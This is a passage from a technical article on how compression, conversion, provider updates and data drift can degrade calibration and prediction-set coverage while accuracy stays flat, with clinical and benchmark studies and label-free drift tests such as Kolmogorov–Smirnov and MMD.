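The top diagnosis is heart failure at T = 1 and pneumonia at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature made the most likely first token even more likely, but "failure" and "attack" remained equally likely.

The study therefore shows that coverage can collapse while the trained model and the task stay the same, but it does not show that accuracy also stayed constant. Changing the temperature is guaranteed to preserve accuracy when the temperature divides the candidate labels' own logits, as in the hospital's classifier. A team that uses a language model as a classifier should count flips even if it has changed only the temperature.

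### Why a new threshold does not restore small sets

Refitting the threshold brought coverage on MMLU-Pro back to 90%, but the lists then held 7.1 options out of an average of about 9.5, too many to be very useful.

Refitting moves the threshold until it admits about 90% of the true labels, but it does not control how many wrong labels are also admitted. Suppose that before pruning, a threshold of 0.80 admits 90% of the true labels and an average of one wrong label per case. Pruning then blurs the difference between similar categories, so the threshold must rise to 0.97 to admit 90% of the true labels, and it now also admits an average of eight wrong labels per case. The average set grows from 1.9 labels to 8.9, by the identity above. Any lower threshold would miss the coverage target. Adjusting the temperature cannot restore the lost distinctions, because it does not change the ranking of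 labels within each case.

Shihab and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after setting half the weights in its main layers to zero. They compared two standard pruning methods. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output close to the original. They also tested a modified version of each, which tries to keep the weights that most affect the nonconformity scores. On DBpedia-14, with a new threshold for each pruned model, the averages over five runs with 95% intervals were:

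| Pruning method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.310 ± 0.010 | 0.901 | 11.2 ± 0.42 |
| Modified Wanda | 0.295 ± 0.009 | 0.902 | 9.0 ± 0.34 |
| SparseGPT | 0.347 ± 0.010 | 0.901 | 10.1 ± 0.36 |
| Modified SparseGPT | 0.366 ± 0.009 | 0.902 | 8.6 ± 0.30 |

Plain Wanda scores higher on accuracy than modified Wanda, but its sets average 11.2 labels, compared with 9.0 for modified Wanda at the same coverage. On average, plain Wanda's sets include 10.3 of the 13 wrong labels and modified Wanda's include 8.1. The accuracy intervals overlap slightly, so the difference in accuracy could be chance. The comparison between modified Wanda and plain SparseGPT is clearer. SparseGPT is about five points more accurate, but its sets are about one label larger, and the intervals don't overlap for either measure. A team choosing between these two by accuracy would pick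 the one with less informative sets.

Such reversals were the exception. Across five datasets and three levels of pruning, modified SparseGPT had higher accuracy than plain SparseGPT in 11 of 15 comparisons and smaller sets in 13. All four models in the table are poor classifiers, with accuracies below 40%, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-functioning model would behave after mild compression.

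Fewer comparisons include the unpruned model. On the same dataset, pruning half the weights of the larger Llama-3-8B with SparseGPT doubled the average set from 4.5 labels to 8.9, but accuracy also fell from 0.78 to 0.61, which accuracy monitoring would catch. For RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, accuracy fell only from 0.963 to 0.934 while the average set grew from 1.43 labels to 2.31. This would be a good example of damage that accuracy hides, but the set sizes are puzzling because both versions are right more than 90% of the time, so the top label alone would meet the target. The comparison should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

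### Flips after compression and conversion

Steps 5 and 6 concern the prediction sets, so the flip count in step 4 is the relevant number for users who see only the top label. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which proposed this measure, accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the number of flips by 43% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options.

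The paper also explains why changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average margin, or gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The smaller margin made wrong answers easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers become right, but the higher rate of change roughly makes up for that.

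In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (November 2026), Rane applied the same test to the conversion step that precedes most releases on phones and servers. Rane converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used tools, and compared every top label with the original's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. Rane first checked the noise level, as in step 2, by running the original a second time, and the outputs were identical. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers also reproduced every top label.

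By contrast, converting the image classifier ResNet 50 to 8-bit integers with one tool changed the top label on 4.07% of images, while accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion fixed 102 errors and introduced 114. The other 100 or so changes replaced one wrong label with another. In a typical case from another tool, the original model gave an image of a dog a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After conversion, the probabilities were 0.12 and 0.16.

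Some of this disagreement comes from the arbitrary choice of sample images, 256 in this case, that the tool uses to set the integer ranges. Two conversions made with the same tool but different samples disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, nearly as often as the first disagreed with the original. A team that rebuilds its converted model with a new sample has in effect released a new version, and should replay it.

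Accuracy was enough to catch the problem with 8-bit conversion in two networks designed for phones. Every converted version of MobileNetV3 lost between 2.6 and 55 percentage points of accuracy, and every converted version of EfficientNet lost between 9 and 84.

Rane also tested a check that takes less work and needs no labels. Before any conversion, he picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool of 2,000, and raised an alarm if the top label of any of them changed. This caught all 40 versions of the image classifiers that changed the top label on at least 0.5% of the test images, with no false alarms among the exact conversions. Low-margin images change labels much more easily than others. For example, one conversion of ResNet 50 changed the top label on 51 of these 200 images, compared with 10 of 200 random ones.

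The flip rate on such a probe set overstates the rate in normal use. The probe set also detects only changes in the top label, so it would have missed the engineer's change at the hospital. Saving the full scores on the same 200 inputs takes almost no extra effort and would also show changes that leave the top label the same.

### Calibration after pruning and quantization

Evidence on calibration is less clear, partly because compression often also lowers accuracy. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested the models on eight datasets. Attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. With up to eight layers removed, accuracy usually fell by less than 6 percentage points. The ECE of the Mistral and Llama models tended to rise as more layers were removed.

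Tropeano and colleagues highlight Llama-3 8B on TweetEval, a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment, where ECE fluctuated more than accuracy did. Accuracy also changed, rising from 0.520 to 0.624 with eight layers removed and then dropping to 0.398 with 12. An accuracy monitor would therefore have raised an alarm too, but it would not have shown how much calibration changed or in which direction.

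On sentiment tasks, by contrast, the two Qwen models' ECE improved. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. Removing 16 layers from the larger Qwen model reduced its accuracy on TweetEval from 0.656 to 0.559. A team that monitored ECE instead of accuracy could therefore approve a compressed model that had become worse.

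Quantization has similarly mixed effects. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit versions of eight language models with the originals on nine datasets, for 72 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the share of combinations in which each measure worsened.

| 4-bit method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
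|---|---|---|---|---|
| nf4 | 84.7% | 66.7% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| GPTQ, adjusted on Wikipedia text | 76.4% | 58.3% | 63.9% | 83.3% |

GPTQ is a quantization method that uses sample text to reduce rounding error. With both methods, accuracy worsened more often than ECE did. These shares count every decline, however small, so they don't show which measure worsened more. But they are evidence against the idea that compression typically worsens calibration without affecting accuracy. In most of these combinations, a large enough replay would have detected a change in accuracy as well.

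Yang and colleagues also found that the best sample text for GPTQ depends on which behavior the team wants to preserve. The mixture that best preserved a model's decisions about whether a question was answerable was not the best one for ordinary multiple-choice questions. A replay set drawn from a standard benchmark can miss damage to decisions that the benchmark doesn't test.

### Calibration after post-training

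Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pre-training) and then to give answers that people rate highly (post-training). OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it on a subset of MMLU. On the multiple-choice parts of a separate collection of exams, the average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Since the two results come from different questions, they don't establish that accuracy was constant on the questions where calibration worsened. They also date from 2023, so current models may behave differently.

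A simplified calculation shows how training on rewards can have this effect. Pre-training minimises log loss, which is lowest when the probabilities are correct. Now suppose that a calibrated model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and that training penalises departures from the original probabilities. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The probabilities that maximise the expected reward minus the penalty satisfy

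new p(k) ∝ p(k) × exp(p(k) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side increases with p(k), so the answers keep their order. With two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. The top answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is now 92%. GPT-4's actual rewards were more complicated and drew on human ratings, so this shows a possible mechanism and not a reconstruction of what happened.

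Fine-tuning by a customer can have the same effect if it rewards correct choices regardless of their probabilities. A replay test would then show higher mean confidence and few or no flips.

### Silent changes to a remote model

Many organisations rent a model through a provider's interface. The provider may change the number format, the software or the model itself without notice, so the customer doesn't know when a replay is needed. The customer can check for such changes by running a small replay on a schedule, for example every night, with the same prompts each time.

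If the interface returns only labels, low-margin inputs are the most useful for detecting a change in the model. At the flip rates Rane measured on ResNet 50, 20 random inputs would all keep their labels 36% of the time, but 20 low-margin inputs would do so only 0.3% of the time. Low-margin inputs are also the most likely to change labels by chance, because remote systems often return slightly different scores for the same request when they process it alongside other requests or on different hardware. The customer therefore has to measure how often labels change when the model hasn't.

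Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These can reveal a change that flips no label. Suppose that repeated requests to an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the log-probability of the answer, and that an update moves it by 0.05. With ten requests before the update and ten after,

standard error of the difference = 0.02 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.009

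so the shift is more than five times the standard error, from a single prompt. This assumes that the requests vary independently. Ten requests in the same minute may all reach the same machine, so it is better to spread them over several days when measuring the normal variation. The customer should also find out whether the interface applies the temperature before or after it computes the log-probabilities. If it applies it afterwards, a change of temperature will leave them untouched.

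Identifying the running configuration from one ordinary request is harder. For each question, Doula and Mühlhäuser counted how many labels would pass each of the 12 thresholds, and trained a small model to guess the configuration from those counts. They used the highest threshold among the configurations that remained plausible. On MMLU-Pro, this met the coverage target, but the lists grew from 7.1 to 8.6 options, partly because the method also sets a stricter target for each threshold.

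A shift in log-probabilities shows that something changed, but not whether the change did any harm. To find out, the customer has to run the full labelled replay, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the old version. The customer can still compare the two versions if it saved the old version's scores for every label in the frozen set while that version was in service.

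## Evidence from deployed systems as their data change

A model can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because patients, diseases, equipment and record-keeping change. A replay test can't detect this, because it reruns the same frozen cases and gets the same scores. The evidence has to come from studies that follow a fixed model over months or years. Most of these studies follow medical models that predict a yes-or-no event, and they track AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, instead of top-1 accuracy. They therefore support the claim about accuracy only by analogy.

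### How far AUROC can stand in for accuracy

For a yes-or-no event, neither measure reacts when the probabilities merely become too extreme, as they do after a cut in temperature. But the two react differently when the event becomes rarer. Suppose patients who have the event still get the same range of scores as before, and so do patients who don't. AUROC compares one group with the other, so it does not depend on how many patients are in each. But the true odds behind every score change by the same factor:

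true odds = stated odds × (new odds of the event / old odds of the event)

If the event rate falls from 10% to 7%, each patient's odds of the event are multiplied by 0.68. A patient with a stated risk of 30% then has a true risk of 22%, and the calibration intercept is ln 0.68, or −0.39. Top-1 accuracy can still improve. If the model gives a risk above 50% to 20% of the patients with the event and 1% of those without it, accuracy rises from 91.1% to 93.5%, because more patients are now in the group without the event, which the model classifies more accurately.

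For a rare event, accuracy is at least as poor a guide to calibration as AUROC. For a common event it is somewhat better, because many patients have scores near the 50% cut-off and a general rise in scores moves some of them past it. The analogy between accuracy and AUROC is weakest with several labels, because top-1 accuracy can change even when the AUROC for each label is stable. If a model's pneumonia scores all rise together, the ranking of patients by pneumonia score does not change, but pneumonia may replace heart failure as the top diagnosis on some reports.

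### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

The most direct field evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The models, their inputs and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout. Each table cell gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

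| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

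In System A's first six months, the confidence interval for AUROC still overlapped the one from validation, but the interval for the slope (0.82 to 0.94) lay entirely below its earlier range (0.97 to 1.05). Someone monitoring only AUROC would have had little reason to act. In System D, by contrast, AUROC fell by 0.07 in total, the largest drop of the four systems, and the slope fell less than in the others, so monitoring AUROC would have caught the problem.

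Kopanitsa does not report top-1 accuracy, but it would probably have been uninformative for System A. Only about 9% of the system's predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care, so always predicting "no" would have been about 91% accurate.

Some of the fall in the slope may reflect the same loss of ranking that AUROC measures. Suppose the log-odds of patients with and without the event follow two bell curves of equal width, the model starts out calibrated, and the width does not change. Then

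slope now = Φ⁻¹(AUROC now) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC at the start)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A fall in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.81 implies a slope of 0.96. A fall to 0.79, the lower end of System A's interval for the first six months, implies 0.88, which is the slope Kopanitsa observed. So the early miscalibration could come from a loss of ranking too small for AUROC to confirm. The later AUROC of 0.78 implies a slope of 0.84, and the observed slope was 0.71, so weaker ranking accounts for only about half of the later fall. Either way, the slope gave the clearer warning.

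The direction of the error is less certain than the table suggests, because Kopanitsa does not state how the intercept was estimated. If the slope was held at 1, System A's later intercept of −0.36 means that its risks were too high on average. If the intercept and slope came from a single regression, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 41%, but a stated risk of 5% corresponds to 8%. Stated risks below about 22% would then be too low, and most of System A's patients were probably in that range. Ward teams used the system's scores to list patients who might need more care, so overstated risks would make the list too long, and understated risks could leave patients off it.

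Worse calibration was more closely associated with changes in how data reached the models than with changes in the patients. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure for changes in the event rate was 0.18, and demographic changes showed no clear association. The missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet arrived. These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

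The alerts may also have affected the results. If 40 of 100 patients would have needed intensive care, and alerts lead to early treatment that spares ten of them, the observed rate is 30%. A correct risk of 40% then looks too high. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it. The study also excluded systems that were retrained or given new thresholds, which leaves out any whose owners noticed a problem and fixed it. All four systems are anonymous and belong to one organisation, so these changes may differ in size elsewhere.

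### Stable ranking and moving risk levels

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) had already documented this pattern in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to United States veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimates grew for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growth to changes in the rate of kidney injury. A related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), found the same pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission. It also reports that overestimates grew as event rates declined, which the formula for a rarer event predicts.

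In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues divided 25,344 admissions from a registry of intensive care units in southern Poland into five consecutive periods. They tested a model of death in intensive care four times, each time fitting it to the earlier periods and testing it on the next one. Nobody used the model to treat patients, so alerts could not have influenced the outcomes. AUROC on the unseen periods ranged from 0.752 to 0.795, and the calibration slope ranged from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last period, however, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did, giving a calibration intercept of −0.204.

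The error would hardly have changed top-1 accuracy, even though death was common here, which should make accuracy more sensitive to the error than it would be for a rare event. With an intercept of −0.204 and a slope near 1, the model gives the wrong top label only to patients with a stated risk between 50% and 55%, whose true risk is between 45% and 50%. If a tenth of all patients were in that band, correcting their labels would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point.

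The gap of 3.9 points should be read with some caution. It amounts to about 200 deaths, and 756 of the 5,069 admissions in the last period had an outcome code whose meaning Liberski and colleagues could not confirm with the registry. They counted these patients as survivors because the other outcome fields pointed that way. The number of contributing units also fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last.

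Risk levels can drift in both directions over time. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) applied a score frozen in 2015 to four later surveys. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and the calibration slope between 0.993 and 1.013, but the calibration intercept moved back and forth.

| Survey | Observed rate | Average stated risk | Intercept |
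|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 8.9% | −0.266 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 9.7% | −0.115 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 0.030 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 10.5% | −0.148 |

The event rate alone does not explain the score's errors. Attempts were more common in 2019 and 2023 than in 2015, when the rate was 8.6%, yet the score overestimated the risk in both later years. Respondents' characteristics had shifted towards those that raise the score, so the predicted risk rose more than attempts did. A permanent correction based on the 2017 survey would have made the predicted risks for 2021 too low, with the true odds about a third higher than predicted.

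A change of hospital can have a much larger effect. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, tested a thyroid cancer model at a second hospital. AUROC was 0.896 on test patients from the first hospital and 0.892 at the second, but the calibration slope at the second was only 0.304. The model predicted about 29 cases of treatment-resistant disease among the second hospital's 122 patients, and 18 occurred. Event rates at the two hospitals were nearly equal, so they can't account for the difference. The slope is a rough estimate because there were so few cases.

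### More alerts without a measured loss of benefit

A model's scores can shift without making it less useful. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier records from two German hospitals, then simulated deployment by applying them to records from later years. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, mainly at one hospital, and stayed stable for kidney injury.

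At that hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. Nearly all of the 53 additional alerts per 1,000 patients were false. Top-1 accuracy would not count most of them as errors, because it treats a patient as predicted to have sepsis only when the predicted risk is above 50%, and the alert threshold was about 2.7%. Alerts probably rose because patient records contained more observations each year. Records also grew at the second hospital, but its alert rates remained stable.

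Cabanillas Silva and colleagues then compared the models' net benefit across years and found no significant difference. For an alert threshold t,

net benefit = (true alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 2.7%, each false alert counts about 1/36 as much as a true one. The 53 extra alerts therefore count as much as missing 1.5 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on the nurses' workload and on whether they start to ignore alerts, but the formula includes neither. The researchers chose the threshold to balance the rates of missed cases and false alerts, rather than by asking clinicians how many false alerts they would accept.

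### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Some changes in data are obvious to a radiologist but leave the usual measures of performance almost flat. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. Their model predicted whether each of 14 findings was present. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage became frequent and visits for other illnesses fell, but AUROC averaged over the findings stayed roughly stable.

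A statistical test did detect the change, with some delay, by comparing both the images and the model's outputs with those from an earlier period. The test used black box shift detection (BBSD) for the outputs and needed no labels.

This result shows that AUROC can fail to reflect a change in the patients, but it is weak evidence that the model caused harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 labels, so a failure to recognise it could not count as an error. Software had extracted the true labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may have changed during the pandemic.

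Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to a sample. When they increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the test detected the shift, but AUROC, the Brier score and the other overall measures changed by less than 3%. The Brier score depends on calibration, so it should have risen if the shift had badly damaged the probabilities. Kore and colleagues suggest that it may have changed so little because the model was poorly calibrated to begin with. Results for individual findings changed more than the averages, but the experiment did not show that the detected shifts were harmful.

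The test also needed many images. In one experiment, the researchers gradually replaced part of a sample with X-rays of men. The test never detected the change with samples of 500 images, but with samples of 4,000 it detected the change when 40% of the sample had been replaced. If half the original patients were men, men would then make up 70% of the sample. A department that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000. The COVID-19 analysis succeeded with samples of 500, so the number required depends heavily on what has changed.

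Kore and colleagues describe another way for measured accuracy to stay flat. Suppose a hospital checks the labels of 90 men and 10 women every month to match its patient mix, and the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. Measured accuracy is 90.8%. If the patient mix reverses but the sample stays the same, measured accuracy remains 90.8% while true accuracy falls to 81.2%.

### Strong shifts lower accuracy too

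Experiments on image classifiers measure top-1 accuracy directly, and their results limit the argument so far. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened together as the distortion grew. Both measures also worsened together on rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits. For advertising data, the researchers tracked AUROC because only a quarter of cases were positive. AUROC and the Brier score both worsened as the researchers scrambled more of the inputs.

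These failures occur together because distortion removes information that the model needs, and the model's confidence falls less than its accuracy. If a calibrated classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and its mean confidence falls from 80% to 75%, its ECE rises to at least 0.15. An accuracy monitor would trigger an alert in this case if labels arrived in time.

It would not show how bad the probabilities had become. The table gives the ECE over all the distorted versions of each dataset.

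| Model | CIFAR-10: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
| Ten networks averaged | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

Temperature scaling cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half without changing accuracy, which is direct evidence that accuracy does not determine calibration on shifted data. The upper quartile of ECE after scaling was 0.180, so a temperature fitted to normal images gives limited protection against strong distortions. On the advertising data, temperature scaling slightly worsened the median Brier score, from 0.385 to 0.391.

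Artificial blurring may not resemble the changes that occur in a hospital, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, including new scanners, different tissue stains and different patient populations. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on familiar data and after a shift. The 2019 figures may therefore overstate the miscalibration to expect from a current system. But methods that improved calibration after a shift often worsened it on familiar data. Several of these methods, such as temperature scaling, never change the predicted label, so a team that compared models only by accuracy would miss this trade-off.

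### When to expect flat accuracy and moving scores

The combination is most likely when the event is rare and the alert threshold is far below 50%. Accuracy then depends mostly on the many patients without the event, while decisions depend on whether a patient's risk is, say, 2% or 4%. Systems A and B fit this description, as do the German sepsis models.

With several labels, a change in how common each one is can also lower coverage while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, if the model is about equally accurate on all of them. Suppose the hospital's report classifier is right for 80% of patients with each diagnosis, so its accuracy is 80% whatever the mix. Suppose also that its lists include the true diagnosis for 95% of pneumonias but only 80% of pulmonary embolisms. If embolisms rise by 20 percentage points as a share of patients and pneumonias fall by the same amount, coverage drops by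 3 points. The scores will also underestimate the number of embolisms, so the manager will book too few CT scans.

Accuracy is less likely to stay flat when the inputs lose information, as in a blurred scan or a record with many missing values, because the model then makes more mistakes as well as misjudging its confidence. But a small drop is hard to detect. With two samples of 1,000 labelled reports, a 2-point fall in accuracy is within the 3.5-point margin of error. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin for a change in mean confidence is only 1.3 points, so a mild deterioration can show up in the confidence scores well before anyone can confirm a fall in accuracy.

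## Monitoring output scores without labels

The hospital has a report's scores within seconds, but it may take weeks to confirm the diagnosis, and for some patients nobody ever does. Until then, the hospital can monitor only what it can compute from the scores themselves: the top label, its confidence, the full list of softmax scores and the number of labels that pass the fixed threshold. It can also compute the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the labels:

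entropy = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

The entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 1.39 (ln 4) when four labels are equally probable. For the report with logits 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the engineer's change lowered the entropy from 1.01 to 0.54.

One of these quantities can change while another stays the same. Suppose the model gives a report's four labels scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and after an update it divides the 0.4 equally among the last three labels. The confidence is still 0.6, but the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.11. With the hospital's threshold of 0.87, the prediction set grows from two labels to all four.

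The nonconformity score of the true label is missing from the list because nobody yet knows which label is true. The first report has four nonconformity scores, one per label, and the patient's diagnosis determines which one counts. A team could average the four, weighting each by the model's probability for that label, but the result is only reliable if those probabilities are accurate. After the engineer's change, the average falls from 0.56 to 0.28, but if the patient has a pulmonary embolism, the true label's score rises from 0.86 to 0.96.

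Set size has the same weakness. If the average falls from 2.0 to 1.8 labels, the sets may have lost only wrong labels, or coverage may have fallen by 20 percentage points. Without true labels, only empty sets prove a failure, because an empty set can't contain the right answer. If the sets average 0.2 labels, at least 80% of them are empty, so coverage can't be above 20%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a lower bound on how many labels from the new data a team needs to build useful sets, if the new data may differ from the old in any way.

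### Black box shift detection

BBSD, which Kore and colleagues used on chest X-rays, compares a model's outputs in two periods. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed it for label shift, in which the mix of diagnoses changes but patients with each diagnosis look the same as before. Suppose the hospital's model answers "pneumonia" for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Then

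share of "pneumonia" answers = 0.8 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

where q is the true share of pneumonia patients. If the share of "pneumonia" answers rises from 31% to 45%, q must have risen from 30% to 50%. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, the predicted labels change their distribution if and only if the true labels do. The proof requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each predicted label. With two labels, this only means that the 80% and the 10% must differ.

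The calculation uses only top labels and measured error rates, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. The manager who forecasts CT scans could have used it after the engineer's change, when adding up the scores gave the wrong total. But a test on top labels could not have detected that change, because it also ignores the probabilities.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applied BBSD to the full softmax scores and tested it on many other kinds of change. The simplest version runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's score.

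1. Save the softmax scores of n cases from a period when the model worked well. These cases form the reference window, and the model must not have trained on them.
2. Collect the scores of the m most recent cases, the live window.
3. For one label, take the share of cases in each window whose score is at or below some value x. The statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares over all values of x.
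4. Compare D with the critical value √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m) / (n × m)), where α is the accepted rate of false alarms.
5. Repeat for every label. With K labels there are K chances of a false alarm, so use α/K in place of α (the Bonferroni correction). Raise an alarm if any label's D exceeds its critical value.

For an overall α of 5%, the critical values are as follows.

| Cases in each window | One test | Four labels | 1,000 labels |
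|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.230 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.033 |

The engineer's change would have been easy to catch. Suppose it cut the share of reports with confidence below 0.8 from 60% to 35%. A single test on confidence would then give a D of about 0.25 or more, which is significant with windows of about 60 reports each.

Large windows create the opposite problem, because the test can detect changes too small to matter. If confidences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, raising every one of them by 0.007 gives a D of 0.019, the critical value for two windows of 10,000, though no doctor would notice the change. A busy service therefore needs to decide in advance how large a D matters to its users, and raise an alarm only when D is clearly above that size. Running a 5% test every day also gives about 18 false alarms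 a year even if nothing changes.

### Testing all the scores together

Separate tests can miss a change in how the scores combine. In this example, each row describes half the reports in its window.

| Window | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Live | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
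| Live | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each label has the same two scores equally often in both windows, so D is zero for all four labels. But no live report has the same combination of scores as any reference report. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this kind of change because it treats each report's whole list of scores as one point.

1. Define the similarity of two points u and v as exp(−‖u − v‖² / σ), where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the two windows together.
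2. Compute MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the live window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows). It is close to zero if both windows come from the same distribution. In the example, it is about 0.06.
3. Pool all the cases, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again. Do this 999 times.
4. If b of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000. Raise an alarm if it is below 0.05.

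This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of labels. But in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, it was less sensitive than the separate tests. They changed sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of changes that each test detected.

| Test on the model's outputs | 100 live images | 1,000 live images | 10,000 live images |
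|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each softmax score | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on all softmax scores | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on top labels only | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The top labels alone carried much less information than the scores. No method reliably detected faint changes. Even with 10,000 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

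Some alarms detected real differences that did not hurt the classifier. One dataset contains photographs of objects taken from all sides. When the reference window held views from one 180-degree range and the live window held views from the other, the test found a clear difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The test also raised an alarm on the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which most researchers treat as random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images, but this did not hurt the classifier's performance.

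A t-test on the confidence or the entropy takes less computation, and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses it as a baseline. The test compares only averages, so when run on confidence it would miss the earlier update, which changed a confidence of 0.8 on every input to 0.6 on half of them and 1.0 on the rest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D for that change is 0.5.

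### Estimating accuracy from confidence

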